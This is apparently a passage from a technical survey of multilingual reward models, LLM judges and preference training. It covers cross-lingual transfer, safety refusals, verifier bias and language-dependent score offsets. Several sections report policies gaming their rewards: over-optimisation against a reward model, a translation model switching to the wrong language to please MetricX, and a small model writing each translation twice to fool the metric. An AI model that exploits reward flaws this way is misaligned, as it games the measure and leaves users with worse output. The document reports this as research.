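
| Reported gain | Measured against | Check by native speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CARE, better cultural answers | GPT-4o's grades | GPT-4o's grades correlated at 0.93 with theirs |
| M-Prometheus, better picked answers | Llama 3.3's preferences | None reported for the picked answers |
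| mR3, better explanations | Human ratings | 20 speakers of 12 languages gave the ratings |
| mR3, better policy on open-ended questions | GPT-4.1-mini's preferences | None reported for the answers |
| Fu and Lu, more accurate verdicts | Known correct answers | None reported for the verdicts |

The most direct check is the mR3 ratings, in which the 20 annotators scored explanations from 1 to 3. When the judges reasoned in the annotators' languages, mR3 14B scored 2.78 for factual correctness and 2.67 for logic, while its base model scored 2.06 and 2.05. Some annotators said they preferred reasoning in their own languages to English reasoning. But they rated the quality of the explanations, not whether they agreed with the judge's choice of answer, and there were fewer than two annotators per language on average.

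The Basque and Spanish study shows how much the source of the labels can matter. Zubiaga and colleagues tested their judges on RECON and FLASK, both of which they translated from English. GPT-4o wrote the RECON answers to match intended scores, much as in the training data, while people scored the FLASK answers. The table shows the correlation with the correct scores before and after training the judges on all three languages.

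| Judge | Test | English | Spanish | Basque |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latxa 8B | RECON (model-made scores) | 0.53 → 0.84 | 0.50 → 0.72 | 0.46 → 0.74 |
| Latxa 8B | FLASK (human scores) | 0.30 → 0.39 | 0.19 → 0.26 | 0.21 → 0.31 |
| Latxa 70B | RECON (model-made scores) | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.71 → 0.86 | 0.75 → 0.83 |
| Latxa 70B | FLASK (human scores) | 0.59 → 0.44 | 0.48 → 0.35 | 0.42 → 0.34 |

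Training made the large judge better at predicting GPT-4o's intended scores but worse at predicting human scores. Elsewhere the paper gives somewhat lower starting values on FLASK for this judge, which would make its decline smaller. With each round of training, the judge gave the top score of 5 more often. It became slightly better at rating conciseness and readability but worse at rating logic and factual accuracy. GPT-5.2, with no judge training, reached 0.68 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.61 in Basque on the human scores, well above either version of Latxa.

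FLASK's questions and rubrics also differ from those in the training data, so human scoring may not be the only reason for the drop. Language is an unlikely cause, because the large judge dropped at least as much in English as in Spanish or Basque.

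## What preference training in one language changes in others

A better reward model matters only if it leads to a better policy. Developers rarely have preference data in every language their users write. Preference training in English alone makes a multilingual model slightly more helpful in other well-resourced languages and much less likely to write toxic text in them. It is harder to teach models to refuse harmful requests in languages such as Hausa and Igbo, even with training data in those languages. Improvements on reasoning problems carry over to many other languages, but training in one language can also damage skills in others.

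### Helpfulness in the languages left out

*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, from 2024, compares preference training in one, five and 23 languages. The policy was Aya 23 8B, which Cohere had trained on example answers in all 23 languages but not on preferences. The researchers took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and machine-translated them into the other 22 languages. Each prompt had two answers. Command R+, a multilingual model, wrote one directly in the prompt's language. Command, a mainly English model, wrote the other in English, and a program translated it. Cohere's reward model ranked the two answers.

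The researchers used these pairs for DPO. They also tried an online method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which uses the translated prompts but not the stored answers. During training, the policy writes two new answers to each prompt, and the same reward model scores them. The difference between the two scores determines how strongly training favours one answer over the other.

GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained policy with the original Aya on 200 prompts per language. It could declare a tie, so a policy can win more often than it loses even with a win rate below 50%. Each table cell gives wins, then losses.

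| Training languages | Prompts | DPO, all 23 languages | Online, all 23 languages | DPO, languages left out | Online, languages left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 50,000 | 43.3%, 40.6% | 46.4%, 38.9% | 42.9%, 40.9% | 46.3%, 39.3% |
| Five | 50,000 | 43.8%, 39.1% | 54.4%, 35.8% | 43.3%, 39.5% | 54.9%, 35.5% |
| All 23 | 50,000 | 47.0%, 37.1% | 54.0%, 38.0% | None left out | None left out |
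| All 23 | 230,000 | 50.2%, 39.0% | 53.4%, 37.0% | None left out | None left out |

DPO on English pairs helped mainly in English, where the policy won 52.0% of comparisons and lost 33.5%, a lead of 18.5 points. Its lead in the other 22 languages was 2.0 points. Online training on English prompts gave a smaller lead in English (9.0 points) but a larger one elsewhere (7.0 points). The English figures come from only 200 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about seven points.

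Adding Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese to the English training data raised the win rate in the languages left out from 46.3% to 54.9% with online training, but only from 42.9% to 43.3% with DPO. The averages cover different languages (22 after English-only training and 18 after training on five), but this can't explain the online increase, because the average over all 23 languages rose by almost as much. The averages also imply a win rate of about 52.6% in the five training languages, so the other 18 gained at least as much as those five. Training on all 23 languages brought no further gain here, though on summarization it raised the online win rate from 65.1% to 70.7%.

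These 18 languages were missing only from the preference training. Aya had already learned to answer in them, so the result provides little evidence about languages in which a model writes poorly.

The translation cue described earlier weakens the evidence from DPO, because the reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time. The researchers wanted to steer the policy away from translationese, and more natural wording is an improvement. But English pairs contain no translated answers, so some of the gain from adding languages to DPO may come from style. The online results avoid this problem because the policy never trains on the stored pairs.

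A second weakness of both methods is that a model, GPT-4 Turbo, judged the outcome. On answers by Command and Command R+, the reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo 87.3% of the time across the 23 languages. Training a policy to score well with the reward model therefore also trains it to score well with GPT-4 Turbo, including by following any shared preferences that speakers of Turkish or Vietnamese don't hold. In the online run with 230,000 prompts, quality fell sharply after half a pass through the data, which is a sign of over-optimization. The table shows the best version saved before that drop. The researchers suspect that training on more languages gave the policy more errors in the reward model to exploit.

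### Learning from the model's own answers

In *CROCO*, Zhang and colleagues avoid the contrast between translated and original answers by having the policy write both answers in each pair. They translated 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The policy wrote 64 answers to each prompt in each language, and the English-trained Skywork reward model scored them. They chose the answer with the highest score and rejected the one closest to two standard deviations below the mean. If the scores average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, the rejected answer is the one closest to 0. Earlier research on English had found that this works better than rejecting the lowest-scoring answer.

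This method's main benefit on tests of reading, knowledge and common sense was that it did not lower average scores. EuroLLM 9B gained 0.4 points on average over the seven languages, and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model gained 0.1. Training the same models to imitate translated example answers lowered their scores by 6.3 and 7.5 points, respectively. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that DPO depends only on which answer is better, so it tolerates translation errors that affect both answers, while models trained by imitation learn to reproduce those errors.

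The gains were clearer on open-ended questions, but their size depended on the judge. With a Qwen model as judge and an adjustment for length, both models beat their original versions in all seven languages. EuroLLM's win rates ranged from 53.8% in Danish to 58.4% in Dutch, and Aya's win rates ranged from 55.5% to 66.3%. With a Mistral model as judge, EuroLLM's win rates fell to between 51.1% and 56.9%, and Aya did slightly worse than its original version in Danish and English. The Skywork reward model is built on a Qwen model, so it and the Qwen judge may favor similar answers. No human evaluators compared the answers.

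Two comparisons bear on transfer. After training on the seven languages, EuroLLM improved by 0.2 to 0.5 points in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which is too little to show much more than that the training did no harm. Zhang and colleagues compared DPO on English pairs with DPO on pairs in the language of the test. English pairs raised scores in the six other languages by 0.4 points on average, and pairs in the test language raised them by 0.85. All of this advantage comes from Italian, where Italian pairs added 3.6 points. Across the other five languages, English pairs did slightly better. The Italian result is also unstable, since training on all seven languages lowered the Italian score by 1.3 points.

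When Zhang and colleagues trained on all the languages together, a pair could combine answers in two languages, for example a chosen answer in German and a rejected one in French. They tested writing the prompt in the language of the chosen answer, the language of the rejected answer or a language picked at random. Matching the chosen answer worked best, with gains or ties in every language except Italian. The other two options lowered scores in most languages, by up to 4.7 points in French, probably because training on a French prompt with a chosen answer in German rewards the policy for replying in the wrong language.

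Online training did not help in a small test on Danish. DPO on stored pairs gained about 0.6 points, while an online version stayed within 0.2 points of the original model. Aya 23 showed the opposite result, but the Danish test covered only one language, and its online version generated only 16 answers per prompt. The advantage of online training may depend on the algorithm or the reward model.

Zhang and colleagues also trained EuroLLM separately in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, and it beat its original version in all four languages. As in Hong and colleagues' DPO test, the preference training was in the target language, so only the reward had to transfer from English.

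### Toxic text

Training a model to avoid toxic text in English also works well in other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same text. For each of 17 languages, they then gave the models about 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and sampled 25 short continuations per prompt. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector, scored the continuations.

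mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, produced at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of prompts before training and 3.9% after. The share fell from 56.8% to 23.2% in Aya 23 8B and from 64.2% to 20.1% in Llama 3 8B. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller effect in the larger models to a training method that changed less than 2% of their parameters. Training also made the text less fluent by an automatic measure and, in the larger models, more repetitive.

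In the Cohere experiment, English DPO gave Aya 23 8B a lead of only two points for helpfulness in other languages. The measures of helpfulness and toxicity are not comparable, but Li and colleagues offer a reason why reducing toxicity might transfer especially well. Each neuron in certain layers of a language model responds to a pattern in the text and, when active, makes particular words more likely. Using a toxicity classifier trained on English comments, they found that 36 of the 196,608 such neurons in mGPT were active before toxic text. Several of these promoted words with related meanings in many languages, such as words for sex in English, Spanish and Russian.

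Li and colleagues tested whether these neurons cause toxic text by lowering their activity directly. Average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. English DPO also made the neurons less active in every language. A policy can stop writing insults in Spanish without training on Spanish preference pairs because the two languages share part of the mechanism.

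Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. It fell more in languages where mGPT represented translated sentences more like their English originals (a correlation of 0.73). Transfer should therefore be weaker still in Yoruba or Quechua, but Li and colleagues could not test this because Perspective API supports only better-resourced languages. They also measured short continuations by language models, a different task from refusing a request.

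### Refusing harmful requests

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested how well training teaches a model to recognise and refuse harmful requests in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). They translated English safety data into the other nine languages and trained Llama 2 7B, first to imitate safe answers and then through PPO with a multilingual reward model.

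The test consisted of plain harmful requests in each language. GPT-4 classified translations of the answers as harmful, harmless (a refusal) or irrelevant. The harmful rate leaves out the irrelevant answers:

harmful rate = harmful answers / (harmful answers + refusals)

| Training | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Safe example answers | 57.4% | 70.6% |
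| Safe example answers, then reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 | 35.6% | 57.0% |

The complete training lowered the rate of harmful responses by 11.4 points in the high-resource languages but only 2.4 in the low-resource ones, although all ten languages were in the training data. Shen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck lies in pretraining, which includes too little text in languages like Hausa and Igbo for later training to be as effective.

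The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. The reward stage made the model that had imitated safe answers more harmful in both groups, so this stage seems to have failed in general. Errors by the translation program could also have spoiled the Kamba training data or hidden some refusals when it translated the answers back into English.

The harmful rate also doesn't show how often the model's answers were irrelevant to the request. Before training, only 24.8% of its answers in the low-resource languages were relevant. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of the actual refusal rate. In the high-resource languages, refusals rose from about 7% of all answers in the untrained model to 58% in Meta's chat version, and in the low-resource languages they rose from 5% to 16%.

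Shen and colleagues also trained models to imitate safe answers in one language at a time. Refusals transferred among high-resource languages, like English and Spanish, but not from them to low-resource languages, like Hausa. Training in a low-resource language helped in neither group.

Training on local data can work well in well-resourced languages other than English. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts, about 900 per language, and to mark each harm as global (recognisable anywhere) or local (recognisable only with knowledge of a culture or its history). One local example, in Filipino, asks why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, should not be educated.

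Aakanksha and colleagues used some of these prompts to generate training data in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. They mixed 15% safety data with 85% general preference data and trained an early version of Aya 23 8B, first on the preferred answers and then with DPO. Harmful answers fell by 54.7% overall and by at least 37% in every language. The model also became more helpful, winning 71% of comparisons with its original version. Training on the preferred answers alone reduced harm about as much (56.6%), so DPO's advantage was in helpfulness.

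Safety training also transferred between kinds of harm. A model trained only on local harms gave 77.8% fewer harmful answers to prompts about global harms, a larger reduction than training on global harms produced. Training on global harms also reduced harmful answers to prompts about local harms, but by less. One possible reason is that a model that can recognise an insult specific to one country has less trouble with obvious harms, but not the reverse. GPT-4 labelled both the training pairs and the test answers, so the results partly depend on how well it recognises local harms.

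### Rewards for correct answers

Problems with known solutions need no reward model, because a verifier can check the policy's answer. Developers can train in any language they can translate the problems into. *GRPO Beyond English*, published by researchers at Apple in August 2026, covers nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families. The researchers trained each model separately in each of 11 languages, and once in all of them together, on puzzles in areas such as arithmetic, logic and geometry. A program generates the puzzles and makes them harder as the policy improves. A correct answer earns one point, plus half a point for the right format and half a point for reasoning in the desired language.

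The table shows the nine models' average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on new puzzles of the kinds used in training. All nine earned the extra half point for reasoning in English.

| Test language | Trained in that language | Trained in English | Trained in the best other language | Trained in all 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 25.6 | 21.8 | 24.6 (Spanish) | 23.2 |
| Chinese | 27.5 | 20.5 | 22.6 (Russian) | 23.1 |
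| Bengali | 30.7 | 22.7 | 25.6 (Telugu) | 24.0 |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 18.9 | 23.1 (Bengali) | 22.6 |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 17.3 | 20.5 (Telugu) | 20.7 |

Training in English achieved 85% of the possible gain in French but only 54% in Swahili. English was not the best training language for any language in the table. Even training in Swahili, the weakest training language, raised accuracy in the other ten languages by 18 to 21 points.

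Much of the advantage of training in the test language disappears on unfamiliar kinds of puzzles. On these, Swahili training raised Swahili accuracy by 7.4 points, and English training raised it by 5.9. For French, training in Russian or Thai worked better than training in French. This suggests that models learn some general reasoning skills that transfer easily, as well as puzzle-specific methods that depend more on the language.

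The same training sometimes sharply reduced accuracy on mathematics problems that were not part of the training. The post-trained version of Qwen3 4B hardly changed on easy problems, but on hard ones its accuracy fell by 15.7 points in the training language and 20.7 points in other languages. The base version, which had no such post-training, gained 14 points on the hard problems in both the training language and the others. Training on English prompts mostly avoided the losses, while training on all 11 languages together reduced them less reliably.

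Another failure appeared only when post-trained Qwen3 models were trained on puzzles in Swahili or Telugu. Their accuracy collapsed on tasks that contain a lot of English, such as English word problems. The models still did well in the language they had been trained in, so a developer who tested only in that language would have missed the damage. The researchers had left out the KL penalty, as is now common, and note that including it might have limited these losses. They also ran each combination only once, so some of the failures could be due to chance.

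The language in which a model reasons can also transfer. When a question came in a language outside the training data, models that had earned the extra half point for reasoning in their training language still reasoned in it 51% of the time. They used the language of the question 35% of the time and English 9%. A model that learned to reason in German may reason in German about a question in Korean, which makes its reasoning hard for the user to check. Rewarding English reasoning gave accuracy 1.3 to 4.1 points higher, depending on the model, with the largest advantages in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili.

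Transfer can also run from other languages into English. *MAPO* (She, Zou and colleagues, 2024) trained mathematics models in nine languages other than English, using preferences from a translation model. For each problem, the policy wrote one solution in English and several in, say, Bengali. The translation model calculated how probable the English solution was as a translation of each Bengali one, and DPO favoured the Bengali solutions for which this probability was highest. This rewards agreement with the English solution even when that solution is wrong, so the method works only if the policy is usually right in English.

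After preference training on pairs that contained no English, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one test rose from 27.7% to 48.8% in Bengali, from 39.4% to 56.0% in Swahili, and from 46.4% to 58.4% in English. On a second test, its English accuracy fell from 52.0% to 45.6%, while most of the other models that She and colleagues trained improved or held steady in English.

### Verifiers that reject correct answers

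In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a simple verifier compares strings of characters. Policies write their answers differently in different languages, so it can reject a correct answer in one language and accept the same number in another. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) measured how often such a verifier rejects correct answers. Three models answered 80 school mathematics problems in English, Japanese and Chinese, eight times each. A more careful program, which recognises the same number in different notations, determined which answers were correct.

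| Model | Correct English answers rejected | Correct Japanese answers rejected | Correct Chinese answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5% | 14.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.2% | 64.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% |

The verifier rejected 308 correct Japanese answers from Qwen3 8B, almost all of which had the number in angle brackets. For the other two models, it rejected correct answers most often in English, mostly because those models added formatting marks around the answer. The bias therefore comes from how each model formats its answers, not from the difficulty of the language. The verifier never accepted a wrong answer.

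Zhou and colleagues warn that training on this reward would suppress correct Japanese reasoning. How much depends on the group of answers that GRPO compares. If a policy writes eight correct answers and puts brackets around six, only the two without brackets receive the reward, so the policy learns to omit brackets, which is wasteful but mostly harmless. If all eight have brackets, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Training does the most harm when the wrong format coincides with good reasoning, because it then makes both less likely.

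The problem is easy to fix. A verifier that ignores the extra characters would accept about 95% of the rejected Japanese answers, and asking for a bare number almost eliminated the differences in rejection rates between languages on a separate set of 20 problems. Training without such a fix may not reduce these differences. In a test with only 17 prompts, GRPO raised Qwen3 8B's true accuracy from 64.7% to 73.5%, but the verifier's error rates remained just as uneven across languages.

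Even with a fair verifier, the models did worse in Japanese, partly because they found correct answers in some attempts but didn't settle on them. When Zhou and colleagues took the most common of Qwen3 8B's eight Japanese answers to each of the harder problems, 47.8% were right. Accuracy rose to 66.3% when they also counted the answers from the English and Chinese solutions. This may help explain why reasoning transfers so well, since training in another language could make a correct Japanese answer more likely without teaching the solution from scratch.

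### Translating into the wrong language

Translation has no single correct answer, so training usually relies on a learned score. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used MetricX, a Google model that rates translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). Low-resource languages often lack human translations for comparison, so the researchers gave MetricX only the original sentence and the policy's translation. This input did not indicate which language the user had asked for.

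In one example, a model had to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. A Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English paraphrase scored −3.08, both close to perfect. Because answers to the same prompt can be in different languages here, even a small offset between languages can lead GRPO to favour the wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX3 8B, a multilingual translation model, to translate from 22 languages into many others. With MetricX as the only reward, the share of translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. They then added two checks to the reward. A program that identifies languages gives the lowest possible score to any translation in the wrong language. A second program matches words in the original to words in the translation, which penalises omissions and additions:

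reward = −25 if the language is wrong, otherwise MetricX score + 20 × word match

The word match ranges from 0 to 1. The resulting method is called WALAR. In the table, spBLEU measures overlap with human reference translations, which average 62 tokens.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 7.67% | 83 | 17.3 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40 | 2.4 |
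| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 13.0 |
| WALAR | 4.44% | 65 | 19.5 |

The language check alone did not stop the policy from adding material that was not in the source text. A developer could easily have missed this, because the policy trained without the word match scored slightly higher on xCOMET, another learned score, than the one trained with WALAR (71.9 to 71.3). Its spBLEU score, however, was lower than the original model's. A policy can exploit weaknesses that several learned scores share, so using one to check another gives limited protection.

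A smaller model, with half a billion parameters, exploited MetricX differently. It learned to write every translation twice, and MetricX treated the second copy as a human reference that the first matched perfectly. The larger models did not do this.

Human evaluators also preferred translations from the model trained with WALAR to those from the original model. From English into Kannada, they chose the trained model's translations in 51% of cases and rated the two equal in 39%. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, the figures were 42% and 34%. For Swahili, the share of translations in the right language rose from 83% to almost 100%. Translations into languages that Liu and colleagues had left out of the training also improved, so correcting the reward in some languages helped the policy in others.

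## The same answer scored differently in different languages

A reward model can rank answers correctly within each language and still score the same answer higher in some languages than in others. The standard training method allows this, and researchers have measured it in both reward models and LLM judges. The offset does no harm as long as developers only compare answers in the same language. But it changes which answers pass a fixed threshold, and it can lead a policy to learn to answer in the wrong language.

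### Why training leaves the level open

As explained earlier, the Bradley–Terry loss stays the same if every score changes by a number c(x) that depends only on the prompt, including its language. The number drops out of the gap between two answers:

[r(x, y_chosen) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_rejected) + c(x)] = r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)

Adding more Hindi pairs would not correct a Hindi offset, because both answers in each pair get the same extra points.

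A simplified picture of the last layer shows where an offset might come from. Suppose the internal state at the end of an answer is the sum of m, which represents the content, and v, which represents the language. A linear layer with weights w then gives the score w·m + w·v. Training adjusts w until w·m separates good answers from bad ones, and w·v takes whatever value those weights produce. Real representations don't split this neatly, but there is no reason to expect the language part to contribute exactly zero.

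Preference pairs that mix languages would constrain the offset. If the preferred answer is in German and the rejected one is in French, the gap between their scores includes the difference between the German and French offsets, so the loss depends on that difference. A dataset in which both answers in each pair are in the same language doesn't provide this information.

The derivation shows that offsets are possible, but not how large they are or which languages they favour. It also doesn't apply to prompted LLM judges, which have no Bradley–Terry training of their own.

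### What an offset does to a threshold

If answers score b points higher in Hindi than in English, pairwise accuracy doesn't change, but the offset has the same effect as lowering the Hindi threshold by b points. The change in acceptance rate depends on the spread of the scores. If scores are normally distributed and the threshold accepts half of the English answers, the Hindi acceptance rate rises to 60% with an offset of a quarter of a standard deviation, 69% with half a standard deviation, and 84% with a full one.

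### Eight scorers in 23 languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) measured these offsets in four LLM judges and four scalar reward models. It used 100 items from each of RewardBench's four categories, in English and in the M-RewardBench translations into 22 other languages. The judges received their instructions in the language of the item and graded answers from 1 to 5. The researchers analysed only the rejected answers' scores, because they vary more than those of the chosen answers.

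The table gives the averages for some of the languages. The reward models use different scales, so Zhou and colleagues rescaled the scores before averaging them.

| Language | LLM judges, average grade | Reward models, rescaled average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Persian | 3.50 | 0.17 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Arabic | 3.39 | 0.22 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
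| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The judges' average scores differed by half a grade between Hindi and Italian, but Hindi is an outlier, and the other 22 languages were within 0.31 of each other. The reward models gave their lowest scores in English and higher scores in languages with a smaller share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large collection of web text (rank correlation −0.81). The correlation was weaker for the judges. Indonesian is an exception. Zhou and colleagues class it as having less data than Chinese, but the reward models scored both equally low.

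The scorers agree on which languages are at the extremes but on little else. The correlation between language averages was 0.59 for the two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B and close to zero for some other pairs of scorers. The offset therefore depends partly on the individual model. Two newer judges showed the same general pattern on safety and hard chat. Average grades differed across languages by 0.55 to 0.63 for GPT-4.1-mini and by 0.71 to 1.28 for Qwen3 32B.

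The rescaled scores are hard to interpret because the paper's description of the rescaling doesn't match its detailed results. Acceptance rates are clearer. For each scorer and category, Zhou and colleagues used the median score as the threshold for all languages. For the reward models, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates was 20.1 points on reasoning and 43.0 on hard chat. These appear to be averages over the four models, so a single model can have a larger gap.

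On the safety items, for example, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model ranks 93% of the English pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian pairs correctly, but it accepts 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the Ukrainian scores would be about 1.2 standard deviations higher.

One item asks why free speech leads to hate speech. In both English and Ukrainian, the model correctly ranks the chosen answer, which challenges the premise, above the rejected answer, which accepts it. But the rejected answer scores −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, a difference of 8.08 points, so a threshold of zero would block it only in English. Zhou and colleagues write that their median threshold also blocked it only in English, which is doubtful. They report median safety scores for this model of −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi,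 so both versions would probably pass a threshold near the overall median.

The paper also overstates how well the scorers rank answers. It describes pairwise accuracy as above 90% across languages, but in its results only one of the eight scorers averages above 90%. The reward model URM falls from 97% on English chat to 56% on Hebrew chat, a drop that an offset alone cannot cause. The paper's main point still holds, because even among languages where accuracy was above 95%, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points.

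### Whether uncertainty explains the higher scores

Models usually perform worse in languages with less data, so higher scores there are surprising. Zhou and colleagues suggest that scorers become more generous when they are less certain. Their main measure of uncertainty is how improbable the base model finds the whole answer:

uncertainty = −Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Averaged over all the reward models, languages with higher uncertainty also had higher scores (rank correlation 0.81). The correlation is weaker in individual models, ranging from 0.35 to 0.67. Within single categories it is sometimes negative, such as −0.66 on reasoning for the Skywork model built on Gemma.

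This measure is hard to tell apart from length. For URM, the average total is 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, but the average per token is 34.0 and 33.5, so nearly all of the difference comes from the number of tokens, roughly 280 against 107. Zhou and colleagues use totals because tokenizers split unfamiliar text into more pieces, which can hide the extra uncertainty in a per-token average. Still, the correlation could reflect a preference for longer sequences of tokens. The per-token values also look wrong, because guessing at random among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would give about 11.8 per token, and a working language model should score much lower.

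Measures that don't use token probabilities better support the uncertainty explanation. URM rates five attributes of each answer, and languages in which these ratings disagreed more had higher scores (0.73). For two of the LLM judges, Zhou and colleagues sampled five explained verdicts per answer and measured how much the verdicts varied in meaning. More variation was also associated with higher scores (0.65 and 0.68).

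They then tested whether uncertainty accounts for the whole effect of language. For each reward model and category, they predicted the scores from the token-based measure alone, the language alone, and both together. The table shows how much of the variation in scores each prediction explains in four of the 16 cases.

| Reward model and category | Uncertainty alone | Language alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
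| BTRM Qwen 2 7B, reasoning | 21.9% | 0.7% | 24.6% |
| Skywork Llama 8B, hard chat | 1.4% | 16.5% | 20.5% |
| URM Llama 8B, safety | 11.5% | 2.4% | 12.4% |
| Skywork Gemma 27B, chat | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Adding the language to the uncertainty measure significantly improved the prediction in 15 of the 16 cases. URM on safety was the exception.

Language alone typically explains only about 3% of the variation in scores, since most of it comes from differences between the answers. But even 3% is enough to produce large gaps in acceptance rates, because it means the language averages have a standard deviation about 0.17 times that of the scores. The highest and lowest of 23 such averages would typically differ by about 0.7 standard deviations of the scores, which gives a gap of about 26 percentage points in acceptance when the threshold is the median score.

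If uncertainty itself raised scores, it should also raise them within a single language. Zhou and colleagues tested this in each of the 23 languages and found no consistent pattern. On hard chat, answers with higher uncertainty scored significantly higher in all 23 languages with BTRM and significantly lower in all 23 with URM. Something about the language itself seems to affect scores, but the regressions do not identify what. A score offset between languages that training never constrained would fit these results for the reward models, but it would not explain the similar pattern in the judges.

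### Whether all answers score higher or only bad ones

Translation may contribute to the differences. Zhou and colleagues describe the non-English data as professional human translations, but Gureja and colleagues made M-RewardBench with Google Translate and human review. English is therefore the only language in the experiment with original text, and it also has the lowest reward-model scores. Machine translation can make a bad answer look better, for example by smoothing out clumsy wording. This effect could vary by language, so it might also explain some of the differences among the 22 translated languages. Testing this would require scoring professional human translations of the same answers.

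The paper's title also implies broader coverage than its languages provide. The paper classifies 17 of its 23 languages as high-resource, including Hindi, Arabic and Persian, and the other six as mid-resource, including Hebrew and Greek. It includes no low-resource languages, so the results don't show what happens in Swahili or Yoruba.

The parallel part of MM-Eval has 122 languages, so it covers many more that have little text. Son and colleagues used it to compare scores for coherent reading exercises with scores for exercises whose passages, questions and answer choices did not belong together. In languages with less data, GPT-4, the open judge Prometheus 2 and a Skywork reward model all tended to score the incoherent exercises higher and the coherent ones lower than in languages with more data.

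Son and colleagues measured how much the gap between scores for good and bad answers varies by language. They divided each language's gap by the largest gap in any language and averaged the results, so a scorer with equal gaps in every language would get 1. GPT-4 got 0.85, Prometheus 2 got 0.59, and the Skywork model got 0.56. They also found that Prometheus 2's explanations often included made-up flaws in good answers and made-up strengths in bad ones, which pulls both scores toward the middle.

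This matters for Zhou and colleagues' results because they analysed only rejected answers. Suppose a judge gives a good English answer 4.0 and a bad one 2.0. The table shows two ways these scores could change in another language.

| | Good answer | Bad answer | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Offset of 0.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Gap shrinks by 40% around the middle | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

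The bad answer scores 2.4 in both cases, so we cannot tell from bad answers alone which of the two happened. The difference matters in practice because an offset lets more good and bad answers pass a threshold, while a smaller gap lets more bad answers pass and can block good ones.

If scores shrink toward the middle, correct answers should lose points and rejected ones should gain them, which would also reconcile results that otherwise conflict. Several earlier studies found that judges give lower scores in low-resource languages, including one by Fu and Liu that tested judges only on correct reference answers. The spread of the reward models' scores is also consistent with shrinking. After Zhou and colleagues removed the differences in averages, the standard deviation was 5.92 in English but about 4.7 in Persian, Turkish and Hindi.

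Scores shrinking toward the middle of the scale can't explain everything, though. On ordinary chat, the judges gave even the rejected answers an average of 3.72 in English and 4.14 in Hindi. Both averages are above the midpoint of 3, so shrinkage would have made the Hindi average lower than the English one. Zhou and colleagues could check this without new data, because they must have scored the chosen answers too to calculate pairwise accuracy.

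Comparisons with human ratings can show that a judge is too generous, not just that its scores differ between languages. They provide some support for inflated scores. Hada and colleagues (2024) compared LLM judges with 20,000 judgments by native speakers of eight languages. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) summarises the study as finding that the judges systematically scored too high, while Son and colleagues describe it as finding higher scores in low-resource languages. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, LLM judges may do worse in low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts but are mostly consistent in high-resource languages.

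A newer reward model may have smaller offsets between languages. In *CROCO*, Zhang and colleagues inspected the scores that Skywork-Reward-V2 gave to answers in English and six other European languages, and judged them consistent within and across languages. Their evidence is qualitative and covers only well-resourced languages written in Latin script, so it doesn't show how the model scores answers in Hindi or Hebrew.

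### English answers next to answers in other languages

In the experiments above, the prompt and the answer were in the same language. A different problem arises when one prompt has answers in two languages, because the offset no longer cancels. Suppose an English answer gets b extra points over an answer in Chinese, and the correct answer deserves a lead of d. Under Bradley–Terry, the correct answer wins with probability

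σ(d + b) if it is the English one, and σ(d − b) if it is the Chinese one

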